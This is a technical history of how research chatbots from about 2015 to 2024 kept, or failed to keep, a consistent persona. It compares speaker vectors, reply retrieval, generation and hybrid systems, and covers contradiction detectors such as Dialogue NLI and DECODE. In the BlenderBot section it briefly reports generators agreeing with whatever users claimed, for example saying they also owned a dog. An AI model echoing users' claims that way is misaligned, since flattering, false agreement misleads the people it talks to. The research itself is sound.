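To test consistency, Li and colleagues wrote 24 pairs of questions to which a coherent speaker should give compatible answers. One pair asks for the country and the city that someone lives in. Another asks "Are you vegan or vegetarian?" and "Do you eat beef?" They generated answers to each pair for 20 randomly chosen users, for a total of 480 pairs of answers. Five crowd workers per pair compared these answers with the corresponding ones from a baseline model without speaker vectors and rated which pair was more consistent.

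With ties excluded, the persona model was more consistent in 56.7% of cases, a modest gain over the 50% expected from equal models. It was clearly more consistent in 6.1% of cases, and the baseline in 1.6%. That is a ratio of almost four to one, but more than 90% of cases showed no clear difference. Averaging the five ratings may have hidden some clear differences, since one judge's strong preference is diluted when the others' are weak. The test also compared the two models only with each other, so it did not measure how often either contradicted itself.

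Li and colleagues call the baseline strong because a consensus answer is often a reasonable guess. For instance, "I'm not pregnant" is an excellent consensus answer, whereas "I'm pregnant" is consistent only for a speaker who also says she is female.

They show sample answers for two users. The first comes from England, lives in London, studied business and is 18, no matter how the questions are worded. The second gives Indonesia as his home town and says he lives in Jakarta, but answers "England, you?" when asked where he is from. He also gives two different majors, business and psychology, and two different ages.

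The speaker vector probably contained too little about this user to settle such questions. Users in the data contributed about 92 turns each on average, and many may never have mentioned what they studied. Li and colleagues also describe their model as a compromise between a model of one speaker and a model of conversation in general, so it can still give the consensus answer where the vector has little effect. Later researchers tried giving the chatbot its persona as written sentences, which at least state the facts explicitly.

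The formula that Li and colleagues use scores a reply based on the message and the speaker's vector. The vector stays the same throughout, so any consistency it added did not come from a memory of the chatbot's earlier answers.

### How much of this was forgetting?

*Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018) offers two explanations for the inconsistency of early generators: their approach was "memory-free", and naive training produces a model averaged over many speakers. A system can have either fault without the other, though people tend to conflate them.

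The film-subtitle model certainly lacked memory, since its input was a single sentence. A simple calculation shows what this does to a system that samples its replies. Suppose that the model gives four jobs the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and that it draws an answer each time someone asks, without seeing its earlier answers. The draws are then independent, and the probability that two of them agree is:

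0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30

If nobody can hold two of these jobs, the system contradicts itself 70% of the time with two draws. With three draws, the probability that all agree falls to 0.4³ + 0.3³ + 0.2³ + 0.1³, or 0.10.

Memory would fix this if the model used it. With its first answer in the context, the model might give the same answer again 95% of the time, whichever job it had named. Training only on data from one lawyer could achieve almost the same consistency without memory. The model might then give "lawyer" a probability of 0.97 and the other three jobs 0.01 each, so two independent draws would agree with probability 0.97² + 3 × 0.01², or about 94%. Such training would also make the chatbot give the same answer to different users, which memory of a single conversation cannot do.

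Always taking the most likely answer did not prevent contradictions. The film-subtitle model could contradict itself without sampling, and so could the Twitter models, for which Li and colleagues used a beam search that kept 200 unfinished replies. The models' answers could change when the question was reworded.

The encoder turns "what is your job?" and "what do you do?" into two different vectors. Sutskever and colleagues found that their translation model gave similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, even if one was active and the other passive. But similar vectors still produce slightly different probabilities. Suppose "lawyer" has a probability of 0.31 and "doctor" 0.30 after the first question, and these figures are swapped after the second. A greedy system would answer "lawyer" to the first question and "doctor" to the second, whereas a system that samples would behave almost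 identically in both cases.

Such near ties are common when many speakers have answered the same question differently. The log probabilities of "Twenty-five" and "Five" in the 2015 list differ by only 0.02, so a slight change could put "Five" ahead. Sensitivity to wording and training on many speakers therefore make each other worse. In a model of a single speaker, one answer would be far ahead of the rest, and the small shifts caused by rewording would not change which answer came first. If the model treated every version of a question alike, a greedy system would give the same answer each time despite near ties, although the London example shows that it could still contradict itself on questions about different but related facts.

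The training objective is harder to assess. It adds up the log probabilities of separate replies without comparing them, so a model isn't penalised for answering as a lawyer in one example and a doctor in the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016) criticises this focus on the next turn. In one of its examples, two copies of a model talk to each other and after three turns only repeat that they don't know what the other is talking about. The paper proposes rewarding a model for how a whole simulated conversation goes. According to *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, though, the rewards favour turns that are easy to answer, add something new and stay related to the previous turn. None of them checks for contradictions, which later researchers trained separate classifiers to detect.

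With the right data, an objective that rewards only the next reply could still teach a model to be consistent, because people mostly agree with what they said a minute ago. If the input includes the earlier answer and the data identify each speaker, the model has to use that answer to predict the next one well. It can learn little or nothing about consistency from one sentence of context or from lines by unidentified characters. The objective seems to cause inconsistency mainly when combined with short context or unidentified speakers.

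Of the four causes, only the short context is a lack of memory, and lengthening it would have been at most a partial solution in these models. The encoder compresses its entire input into a fixed-size vector, so, according to the 2018 survey, keeping track of earlier text becomes harder as the text gets longer.

Vinyals and Le's helpdesk model may have had the same difficulty. Its vocabulary included markers for speakers and turn changes, which suggests that its input covered more than one message. In one sample chat, a user whose browser keeps crashing tells it that the computer runs Linux. The model's later replies contain a question about whether it is a Windows machine, then the statement "we have linux on your machine", and then a question about whether the machine has Windows XP or Windows 7.

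## Selection and generation compared and combined, 2015 to 2021

Neural networks changed retrieval-based systems at about the same time as they made generation practical. Both kinds of system could now use several turns of a conversation, and researchers began to compare them directly and to combine them. The largest model in these experiments had 9.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Large generative models have since replaced such systems in open conversation, so the scores from these experiments are now of historical interest.

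### Scoring replies with neural networks

*The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus* (Lowe, Pow and colleagues, 2015) contains about 930,000 two-person conversations from chat rooms where people help each other with the Ubuntu operating system. The conversations average almost eight turns, whereas those in the Weibo collections have only a message and a reply. When several people answered the same question, each answer was placed in a separate conversation, so some questions have competing answers.

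Their dual encoder uses only the reading half of a sequence-to-sequence model. A network reads the context and turns it into a vector c, and a second network with the same parameters turns a candidate reply into a vector r. The estimated probability that the reply really followed the context is:

p = σ(cᵀMr + b)

Training sets the matrix M and the number b, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula builds on the rule xᵀAy that Chen and colleagues describe, but its vectors come from a network that reads the words in order. Lowe and colleagues created training data without human labels by pairing half of the contexts with the real next reply and half with a random reply from another conversation.

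The measure of success was recall at k, the share of test cases in which the real reply is among the k highest-scoring candidates. With ten candidates, random guessing gives a recall of 10% at k = 1 and 50% at k = 5. The best dual encoder, which used an LSTM, reached 60.4% and 92.6%, while TF-IDF reached 41.0% and 70.8%.

Recall at k is easy to compute but measures consistency poorly. In one of Lowe and colleagues' examples, two people are discussing whether to move some hard drives. The real reply is about copying files via USB, and the random one explains how to stop a running program. A system can choose correctly by recognising the topic. That would not be enough to reject a reply about the same drives that contradicted what the speaker had just said, but random sampling rarely supplies such a reply. *Deep Retrieval-Based Dialogue Systems* (Boussaha, Hernandez and colleagues, 2019) calls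 random sampling "very naive" and adds that a working system has to choose from far more than ten replies.

Speed matters when a system chooses from a large pool. In *Poly-encoders*, Humeau, Shuster and colleagues (2019) compared three designs built on the transformer, a type of network that relies on attention. Attention takes a weighted average. The network scores each item and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so the items most relevant to the current step count most.

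- A bi-encoder works much like the dual encoder. It turns the context and the reply into one vector each, and the score is their dot product, the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. The system can compute the vectors of all stored replies in advance.
- A cross-encoder reads the context and one candidate together, so every word of the reply can draw on every word of the context. It has to repeat this work for each candidate.
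- A poly-encoder keeps one vector per reply but summarises the context in several vectors, up to 360 in these tests. The reply's vector then determines, through attention, how much each of them counts. A candidate about dogs can therefore draw mainly on the part of the conversation that concerned dogs.

The table gives results for conversations between people playing assigned characters. The times for the cross-encoder are estimates from a smaller run.

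| Design | Real reply ranked first among 20 | Time to score 100,000 replies on ordinary processors | Time on a graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | 84.8% | 0.16 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Poly-encoder, 360 vectors | 86.8% | 0.84 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Cross-encoder | 87.9% | about 37 minutes | about 4 minutes |

The poly-encoder gets most of the cross-encoder's advantage at a speed that a live conversation allows.

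### How an earlier answer changes a score

An invented example shows what happens when an earlier answer enters the context. Suppose a bi-encoder uses vectors of only three numbers, which stand for work, law and medicine. (A real network uses hundreds, and they have no such neat meanings.) The user asks "How was work today?", which has the vector (1.0, 0.2, 0.3). The stored reply "Busy, I saw thirty patients" has the vector (0.8, 0, 0.9), so its score is 1.0 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.07. "Busy, I drafted three contracts" has the vector (0.8, 0.9, 0) and scores 0.98, so the system chooses the reply about patients.

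Now suppose the system has already said "I'm a lawyer", which has the vector (0.5, 0.9, 0). The context vector is the sum of the vectors of the sentences in the context, which is now (1.5, 1.1, 0.3). With the same stored replies and scoring rule, the score of the reply about contracts rises to 2.19 and that of the reply about patients only to 1.47, so the system now gives an answer that suits a lawyer.

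But suppose that the pool also contains "Dull, I wish I'd become a lawyer", with the vector (0.7, 1.1, 0).

| Stored reply | Score for the question alone | Score with "I'm a lawyer" in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Busy, I saw thirty patients | 1.07 | 1.47 |
| Busy, I drafted three contracts | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| Dull, I wish I'd become a lawyer | 0.92 | 2.26 |

When the context includes the earlier answer, this reply ranks first even though it contradicts that answer. The dot product is high for replies on the same subject, whether or not they agree. A cross-encoder could in principle learn the difference because it processes both sentences together, but training against random replies does little to teach it this. Welleck and colleagues later measured how often trained rankers make this mistake.

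### A persona written in sentences

The speaker vectors of Li and colleagues could not settle facts that a user had never mentioned. *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, by Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, instead puts the chatbot's persona into the context as text. Crowd workers wrote 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences, such as "I am a vegetarian" or "I like swimming". Other workers then chatted in pairs, each playing one persona without seeing their partner's. The resulting dataset, Persona-Chat, contains about 11,000 conversations.

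The workers tended to reuse the wording of their personas, so a system could have succeeded by matching words. Another group therefore rewrote every persona in different words. For example, "I love the beach" became a sentence about a day at the seashore.

The main automatic test was recall at 1 with 20 candidates, so guessing would score 5%. For a generator, Zhang and colleagues calculated the probability of each candidate and took the most probable. The two kinds of system used the persona to very different degrees:

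| System | No persona | Original persona | Reworded persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker, TF-IDF matching | 21.4% | 41.0% | 20.7% |
| Ranker, neural with attention to the persona | 31.8% | 50.9% | 35.4% |
| Generator, persona placed before the conversation | 9.2% | 8.4% | 8.2% |
| Generator with attention to the persona | 9.2% | 12.5% | 10.8% |

TF-IDF gained nothing from the reworded persona, which shows that its large gain from the original came from shared words. The plain generator, which compressed the persona and the conversation into a single vector, did slightly worse with a persona than without one. The generator that could attend to each persona sentence separately did better with a persona.

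The rankers' large lead is weaker evidence against generation than it seems, because the rankers were trained for this task and the generators were not. In *TransferTransfo*, Wolf, Sanh and colleagues (2019) took a transformer that had already learned to predict text from some 7,000 books and trained it further on two tasks at once, writing the next reply and picking the real one from a few candidates. A single network could evidently do both. On a hidden set of Persona-Chat conversations, it picked the real reply 80.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for a retrieval-based system and 12.6% for an ordinary generator.

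### Letting the generator read a stored reply

Stored replies were often lively but off the point, and generated ones tended to fit many messages and say little. Several groups tried to get the best of both. Song, Yan and colleagues (2016), in *Two are Better than One*, built a system for Chinese that works in four steps:

1. It searches about seven million message-reply pairs for up to 1,000 whose stored message shares the most words with the user's.
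2. A classifier compares the user's message with the stored message and the stored reply in each pair, and the system keeps the best reply.
3. A generator with two encoders reads the user's message and this reply. The system joins the two resulting vectors, and the decoder starts from them and writes a new reply.
4. The classifier scores the stored reply and the new one against the user's message, and the system returns the winner.

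When a user praised a phone's camera, the search found a reply that meant roughly "I have a crush on it". The generator rewrote it as advice to hurry up and buy the phone instead of just having a crush on it. An ordinary generator, without the stored reply, produced "Haha".

Three people rated the replies to 79 messages from 0 (bad) to 2 (good). The ordinary generator averaged 0.91, retrieval 1.00 and the full combination 1.13. The last step of the combined system chose the newly generated reply about 55% of the time and a retrieved reply otherwise. Because there were so few messages and the raters agreed only modestly, the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gaps. A year earlier, Shang and colleagues had found that generation scored higher than retrieval. Song and colleagues suggest that their own much larger database may explain the difference.

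Weston, Dinan and Miller (2018), in *Retrieve and Refine*, used a simpler arrangement. A retrieval system picks a reply, the program appends it to the conversation after a special marker, and an ordinary generator writes its own reply from the whole text. They trained it on a version of Persona-Chat.

At first the generator largely ignored the retrieved reply. Its perplexity was 31.8 with a retrieved reply, 32.0 with a random one and 31.4 with none. This is not surprising, because copying from a retrieved line about swimming makes the prediction worse when the real reply in the training data is about dogs. Weston and colleagues had tried to prevent this by training on whichever of the top 100 retrieved replies was closest to the real one, but that was not enough.

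They then removed the persona sentences from the generator's input, while the retriever still received them. This forced the generator to rely on the retriever, and the proportion of replies that shared more than 80% of their words with the stored reply rose from 8% to 42%.

Now the generator copied too much, and it made mistakes when it changed only a word or two. One stored reply was about someone breaking their nose while trying to "peak" (peek) in on a jazz concert, and the generator replaced "peak" with "glacier". In the final version, if the generated reply shares more than 60% of its words with the stored one, the system therefore returns the stored one unchanged.

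The hybrid gets specific facts from retrieved replies written by other people, but this also gives it more claims to keep consistent in later turns. In a sample conversation, the final system says that it owns a Nissan Sentra and listens to audiobooks. Both details came from retrieved replies, and neither is in its persona.

*AliMe Chat* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a chatbot from the Chinese online retailer Alibaba that also combines the two methods. According to Boussaha and colleagues, the system retrieves stored question-and-answer pairs similar to the user's question and scores their answers. It returns the highest-scoring answer if the score exceeds a threshold; otherwise, a generator writes one. This suits a retailer because common questions get an answer that somebody has checked, and unusual ones still get a reply.

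Microsoft's XiaoIce, a much larger system, went online in China in 2014 and had reached 660 million users by the time of Zhou, Li and colleagues' *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018). Stored replies gave it good answers on popular topics, and a neural generator covered the rest. A separate component tracked the state of the dialogue. On the messaging service WeChat it had the persona of an 18-year-old girl, and its designers wanted a consistent personality so that users would come to trust it. Like ELIZA, it was also good at dodging questions. When a user asked whether it had ever been in love, it replied that this was its little secret.

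### What people preferred

Three experiments used human judges to compare selection and generation. Dinan and Weston worked on all three, so the experiments are not fully independent. In the first two, crowd workers chatted with a system, rated it from 1 to 5, and guessed which of two personas it had been playing. Each system had 100 conversations.

| Experiment and system | Fluency | Engagingness | Consistency | Persona identified |
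|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***Personalizing Dialogue Agents*** | | | | |
| Ranker with persona | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 81% |
| Generator with persona | 3.08 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 72% |
| Ranker without persona | 3.81 | 3.88 | 3.36 | 59% |
| Generator without persona | 3.17 | 3.18 | 2.98 | 51% |
| Another person | 4.31 | 4.25 | 4.36 | 95% |
| **Weston and colleagues** | | | | |
| Ranker | 3.83 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 73% |
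| Generator | 3.50 | 2.70 | 3.90 | 90% |
| Final hybrid | 3.74 | 3.80 | 3.80 | 65% |

The rankers were more fluent and more engaging in both experiments. On consistency, the ranker with a persona led by 0.30 in the first experiment, but the generator led by 0.29 in the second. Individual ratings had standard deviations of about 1.3, so the standard error of the first difference is roughly √(1.30² + 1.26²) / √100, or 0.18. Both gaps are less than twice their standard error and could well be due to chance. Neither experiment shows that selecting replies makes a chatbot more or less consistent than writing them.

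The training data made a bigger difference. Zhang and colleagues also tested systems trained on film subtitles. A generator scored 1.96 for consistency, and a ranker that returned stored subtitle lines scored 2.06. Both scored about a point or more below every system trained on Persona-Chat, in which each speaker kept to one character throughout a conversation.

The rankers' replies still came from many people. Persona-Chat's training set has 955 personas, and a ranker can return a line written for any of them. In an example from *Retrieve and Refine*, a system has to supply the next line for a speaker who has just introduced himself as George. The retrieval-based system returns "hello george my name is pink". The earlier turn was in the context, and the shared name George probably helped this reply rank first.

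The generator in that experiment may have scored high on consistency partly because its replies were bland, which had also kept earlier generators from contradicting themselves. Only 0.4% of its words were rare (fewer than 100 occurrences), compared with 4.0% for the ranker and 3.0% for people. But the judges identified its persona 90% of the time, so its replies were not simply evasive, and they seem to have kept closer to the few facts it had.

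The hybrid's persona was harder to identify than the generator's or the ranker's, presumably because its generator no longer had access to the persona sentences. When other judges compared single replies, they showed a small but statistically significant preference for the hybrid's. In the cases where they had a preference, they chose the hybrid's reply over the ranker's 54.5% of the time and over the generator's 53.7% of the time.

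In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) ran the third experiment with the models behind BlenderBot, Facebook's chatbot. They compared a 256-million-parameter poly-encoder, a 90-million-parameter generator and a hybrid of the two. To stop the hybrid's generator from ignoring the retrieved reply, they replaced it in half of the training examples with the reply actually given in the conversation, so that copying often produced the correct output. People read two whole conversations side by side and said which speaker they would rather talk to at length.

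In the first round, each system talked to a copy of itself. Retrieval beat generation by 67% to 33%, with the hybrid in between. Roller and colleagues then changed how the generator picks its words so that it could not end a reply before 20 tokens. In new conversations with people, the generator beat retrieval by 71% to 29%, and the hybrid beat retrieval by 70% to 30%. The hybrid's lead over the generator, 56% to 44%, was not significant.

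The generator was no larger in the second round. The switch from self-chat to human partners may explain part of the reversal, but the minimum-length rule clearly mattered, because much of the apparent weakness of generation came from replies that ended too early. When Roller and colleagues removed the rule and collected new chats with people, the hybrid was again significantly better than the generator. In a separate self-chat test of a model with 2.7 billion parameters, judges preferred the version with the 20-token minimum by 83% to 17%.

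These preferences don't show how often the chatbots contradicted themselves, because the judges were asked whom they would like to talk to, and conversations of about 14 turns gave a chatbot few chances to contradict itself. Roller and colleagues noticed occasional contradictions, less often in the larger generators, which could take in only 128 tokens of the conversation. The generators also tended to agree with whatever the user claimed. If a user mentioned having a dog, for example, the chatbot might say that it had one too and loved walking it. A two-sentence persona could not rule out most such claims.

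### Fit, blandness and speed

Stored replies that fit poorly are a bigger problem in customer service than in casual chat, because often only one answer is right. In *Retrieval-based Goal-Oriented Dialogue Generation*, Gonzalez, Augenstein and Søgaard (2019) built a hybrid by giving a generator the stored reply to a similar past request, then compared it with the same kind of generator working alone. Seven judges compared 100 pairs of replies and found the hybrid's more appropriate 59% of the time and the plain generator's 14%. The plain generator often gave details from the wrong domain. The stored reply helped keep the hybrid on topic, whereas in casual chat stored replies had mainly made the output more interesting.

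Generators remained somewhat bland even when they won. In BlenderBot's conversations with crowd workers, the words "do you have" came up 110 times, compared with 6 times in the same number of human messages. Roller and colleagues reduced this repetition by penalising overused phrases during training, but the change barely affected the judges' preferences, perhaps because they saw each short conversation separately.

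Retrieval kept its speed advantage for longer, because a generator has to run its decoder once for each token. In *Distilling the Knowledge of Large-scale Generative Models into Retrieval Models*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2021) tried to transfer what large generators had learned to faster retrieval systems.

By then open conversation was moving to generation. Most of the models that *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI* (2022) lists as leading are generators, including GPT-3, and today's general assistants also generate their replies. When they retrieve, they usually retrieve documents to read before answering. Researchers still study reply selection, and *A Multi-view Discourse Framework for Integrating Semantic and Syntactic Features* (2025) still tests it on the Ubuntu conversations.

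## Detecting contradictions and filtering them out, 2018 to 2026

Neither retrieval nor generation reliably kept a chatbot consistent, so some researchers added a separate step that checks each reply for contradictions. The checker can compare a new reply with any earlier one in the transcript, including those that no longer fit in the chatbot's context. But it can only reject replies, so the chatbot still has to produce a better one.

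### Consistency as an inference task

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. By 2018 programs could do this fairly well, but not for chat. Welleck and colleagues trained a classifier on an existing dataset of sentences derived from image captions, and it labelled only 46% of their chat sentence pairs correctly. The same classifier reached 86% when they trained it on their own dataset, Dialogue NLI.

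They took the sentences from Persona-Chat and had crowd workers reduce each of 10,832 persona sentences to a triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. "I have a pet dog" becomes (i, have_pet, dog). A program then gave the same triple to lines of chat by people with that persona sentence, if the line mentioned the object or used very similar words. The label of a pair of sentences follows from their triples:

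- **Entailment:** the triples are the same. For example, a line about the speaker's chess tournaments entails "i like to play chess".
- **Neutral:** the triples concern independent facts, such as owning a car and having pets, or one sentence has no triple, as with a greeting.
- **Contradiction:** the relations are opposites (liking and disliking cooking), the objects exclude each other (being short and being tall), or the numbers differ (three sisters and four).

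Two different professions also count as mutually exclusive objects. The method produced about 310,000 training pairs without anyone judging each one, but it introduced some noise into the labels. When three crowd workers checked each of the 16,500 test pairs, at least two agreed with the automatic label in 75% of cases.

### Ranking contradictory replies lower

Welleck and colleagues used their best classifier to re-rank the candidates of a retrieval-based system. If sᵢ is the system's score for candidate i, the new score is:

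sᵢ − λ(s₁ − sₖ)cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the classifier's highest confidence that the candidate contradicts a sentence of the persona, or 0 if it finds no contradiction. The scores s₁ and sₖ belong to the candidates originally ranked first and k-th, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, if the classifier is certain that the top candidate contradicts the persona, that candidate's score falls to sₖ.

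In one of their examples, the persona includes "i love country music", but the system's two highest-scoring candidates express a dislike of it. The table applies the formula to the five candidates they show, with λ = 1, k = 5 and, for simplicity, a confidence of 1 for both contradictions. The penalty is then 0.261 − 0.142 = 0.119.

| Candidate | Original score | Confidence in a contradiction | New score |
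|---|---|---|---|
| yes. i do not like country though. | 0.261 | 1 | 0.142 |
| i hate country music. you? | 0.203 | 1 | 0.084 |
| do you like country music? | 0.185 | 0 | 0.185 |
| i really like country. do you have any pets? | 0.149 | 0 | 0.149 |
| cool, what is your favorite type of music? mine is country. | 0.142 | 0 | 0.142 |

The new winner is a question that makes no claim at all.

To measure the effect, Welleck and colleagues built test sets with 31 candidate replies per case: the real reply, ten that entail a persona sentence, ten that contradict one and ten random ones. They used λ = 1 and k = 10.

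| Subject of the test set | Contradicting candidate ranked first | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Possessions, pets and family | 32.5% | 8.96% |
| Likes and dislikes | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| Personal attributes | 8.0% | 5.7% |

Picking at random would have put a contradicting candidate first in 10 cases out of 31, or 32%. The original ranker therefore avoided contradictions about possessions no better than chance, even though it had the persona in its context. It usually avoided the random candidates, ranking one first only about 12% of the time. Like the bi-encoder in the invented lawyer example, it had learned to match the subject much better than to check for agreement. The 32.5% is not the rate in ordinary use, because a normal candidate pool would rarely contain so many contradictions of one fact.

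Welleck and colleagues also had people chat with both versions, 100 conversations each, and mark every reply that contradicted the persona or an earlier reply. After adjustment for how strict each person was, the share of marked replies fell from 25% to 16%. The standard deviations of these two estimates are 8 and 6 percentage points, so the improvement is plausible but far from certain. The penalty covered only the persona, so it would not stop the chatbot from denying the existence of a brother it had invented two turns earlier.

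### Making contradictions less probable

For a generation-based system, an alternative is to change the model itself. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, trained a model on examples of what not to say as well as on good replies. For a good reply, training minimises the usual loss, −Σ log p(yₜ), where p(yₜ) is the probability of the reply's t-th token. For a contradicting reply, it minimises the unlikelihood loss:

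−Σ log(1 − p(yₜ))

This loss is small when the model gives a token a low probability and grows steeply as the probability approaches 1. A token with probability 0.1 adds 0.11 to the loss, one with 0.5 adds 0.69 and one with 0.9 adds 2.30. The total is the usual loss plus the unlikelihood loss multiplied by a weight, α.

The contradicting replies came from Dialogue NLI. Before the new training, the model often assigned them higher probabilities than consistent replies. When a speaker had just said that they did not like running, "I love running" had a perplexity of 25.5 and "I despise running" had one of 29.9, where a lower perplexity means a more likely reply. After the training, the perplexities were 226.9 and 9.4. Li and colleagues think the contradictions had received high probabilities because they share so many words with the sentence they contradict.

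They also tested both models on whole conversations, each with one contradicting and one acceptable continuation. When the acceptable one was neutral, the standard model gave it the higher probability in 37% of cases and the new model in 70%. When the acceptable one restated a known fact, the figures were 67% and 89%. The model's perplexity on ordinary chat rose only slightly, from 11.4 to 11.8.

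The experiment tested choices between two given sentences, but a chatbot in use writes its own. Lowering the probability of one contradictory sentence does not necessarily lower the probability of every other sentence that contradicts the same fact. The experiment did not count contradictions in text the model had generated, so it did not show how much the method helps in conversation.

### Pairs of replies or the whole conversation

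Dialogue NLI covers little beyond personal facts. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) introduced DECODE, a dataset meant for detecting contradictions on any subject. Crowd workers read the start of a conversation and continued it with a message that contradicted something the same speaker had said. They wrote 17,713 such endings and marked the earlier messages that each one contradicted. DECODE also includes an equal number of ordinary conversations.

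Nie and colleagues compared two ways of using a language network called RoBERTa as a detector. One joins all the earlier messages into a single text and classifies the last message against it. The other compares the last message uₙ with each earlier message uᵢ by the same speaker and keeps the highest probability of a contradiction:

p = max f(uᵢ, uₙ)

They trained both versions on DECODE. In each of the first two tests below, half the conversations ended in a contradiction.

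| Test | Accuracy, whole conversation | Accuracy, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions written by crowd workers | 96.85% | 93.19% |
| Real conversations between people and chatbots | 70.03% | 84.69% |
| Crowd workers' contradictions with the contradicted messages deleted | 34.4% | 78.4% |

In the last test the right answer is always "no contradiction", because the earlier message that the last one contradicted has been removed. The whole-conversation detector still reported a contradiction about two times in three. It must have relied largely on the wording of the last message, since people who contradict themselves on purpose probably write in a recognisable way. Comparing messages in pairs makes that shortcut less useful, and the pairwise detector worked much better on real chatbots, some of which were retrieval-based.

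### When contradictions are rare

An accuracy of 84.69% doesn't show that the detector is good enough to use, because half the conversations in that test ended in a contradiction. Nie and colleagues also ran it on the complete conversations, which contained 381 contradictions in 8,933 utterances, or 4.3%. It flagged 74.28% of the contradictions (its recall), but only 23.94% of its flags were correct (its precision).

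With a recall of 0.7428, the detector correctly flagged 283 of the 381 contradictions (0.7428 × 381). If these are 23.94% of all its flags, it raised about 1,182 flags (283 / 0.2394), about 900 of them false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Contradiction** | 283 | 98 |
| **No contradiction** | about 900 | about 7,650 |

The detector wrongly flagged only about one in ten harmless utterances, but harmless utterances outnumbered contradictions 22 to 1. With equal numbers of both, the same error rates would give a precision of about 88%. A program that never flagged anything would have missed every contradiction but still classified 95.7% of the utterances correctly, compared with about 89% for the detector.

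Contradictions are probably even rarer in ordinary chat, because Nie and colleagues told some participants to goad the chatbots into contradicting themselves. In *CDConv*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) read 200 conversations with two Chinese chatbots and found roughly one contradiction in every 30 turns, counting a user's message and the chatbot's reply as one turn. At that rate, the detector's precision would be about 20%.

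The harm from false alarms depends on how the flags are used. If a chatbot apologised at every flag, four out of five apologies would confuse users. A false alarm does less harm when the system just moves on to its next candidate reply. The harm is also limited when comparing chatbots, as long as false alarms are about equally common for all of them. In Nie and colleagues' data, chatbots' average detector scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the rates of contradiction that people found.

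### Why re-ranking helped less than the detector suggested

Nie and colleagues then used the detector to re-rank replies from the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot. They tried this with beam search and with top-k sampling, which draws each token at random from the 40 most likely. Three people checked the chosen replies for contradictions. The contradiction rates are high throughout because half the conversations were ones in which BlenderBot had contradicted itself.

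| Method | Contradictions according to the detector | Contradictions according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| Beam search, re-ranked | 22.7% | 32.0% |
| Top-k sampling | 29.0% | 31.8% |
| Top-k sampling, re-ranked | 1.1% | 25.6% |
| Most probable of 20 samples, no detector | 29.6% | 29.0% |

By the detector's measure, re-ranking almost eliminated contradictions from the sampled replies, but human evaluators found that it removed about a fifth of them. Nie and colleagues expected the detector's figure for remaining contradictions to be too low, because the same program both chose the replies and graded them. If it misses a contradiction when choosing a reply, it also misses it when grading.

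The real improvement is smaller than the detector's recall of 74% might suggest, because re-ranking works worst in the conversations where it is most needed. Suppose a chatbot has lost track of a fact, and 18 of its 20 sampled replies contradict it. A detector that misses a quarter of contradictions lets four or five of the 18 through, along with the two consistent replies, so most of the replies that pass are still contradictions. Sampling more replies doesn't help, since it adds undetected contradictions and consistent replies in the same proportion.

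Another problem with beam search is that its candidates tend to be slight rewordings of one another, so when the best one contradicts an earlier message, the others often do too. The last row of the table shows that keeping the most probable of 20 sampled replies gave 29.0% without any detector, only a few points worse than the best re-ranked result.

### Contradictions in machine-written replies

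Part of the trouble is that people who contradict themselves on purpose don't do it in quite the same way as chatbots. Zheng and colleagues sorted the contradictions in their 200 conversations by what each reply conflicted with:

| Kind | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier part of the conversation | 54% | The chatbot is in Beijing, then in Shanghai |
| The chatbot's own role | 18% | It says it is in junior high school, then that it is older than the user and in senior high |
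| Another part of the same reply | 16% | It has no children, "only" a daughter |

In the role example, the chatbot answers its own previous message as if the user had written it. Most of the remaining contradictions were about the time of day or facts about the world.

Zheng and colleagues then provoked more contradictions automatically and had people label them, producing 11,660 short conversations. Rewording the user's question was often enough to cause a contradiction. One chatbot said it had eaten breakfast, then said it had not when the question was repeated with a synonym for "breakfast". Both chatbots were sensitive to wording, as the film-subtitle model was, even though they had over a billion parameters and could see the previous exchange.

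Comparing only the chatbot's two replies can miss such contradictions, because the meaning of a short reply depends on the question. For example, "Dogs, cats" conflicts with "I dislike cats" because the user had asked which animals the chatbot liked. On this dataset, a RoBERTa detector was right 75.7% of the time when given the two replies and 78.6% when given the whole conversation. Accuracy rose to 80.4% with three classifiers in sequence, each designed for one kind of contradiction and given the messages relevant to it.

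Nie and colleagues found that pairs work better, but only when the test data differed from the training data. When the two were similar, using the whole conversation gave higher accuracy in their experiment too. Zheng and colleagues tested only on similar data, and their conversations have only four messages, which may explain why their result seems to differ. A detector probably does best when it sees the questions that explain the replies and little else.

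Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024) collected 10,503 contradictory replies and 17,271 consistent ones from eight models for *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*. When answering follow-up questions about something they had supposedly said earlier, most of the models often contradicted it. ChatGPT supplied only 113 of the contradictions, while each of the other seven supplied more than 1,000.

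Seven of the models sometimes contradicted themselves within a single reply. One wrote that it had been to a place and that the place was in a country it had never visited. Such replies made up 8% to 24% of the contradictions sampled from those models, but Sato and colleagues found none in 200 contradictions from DECODE. The models' contradictions were also vaguer. When one of three judges saw a contradiction, the other two agreed 78% of the time for human-written replies and only 30% of the time for the models' replies.

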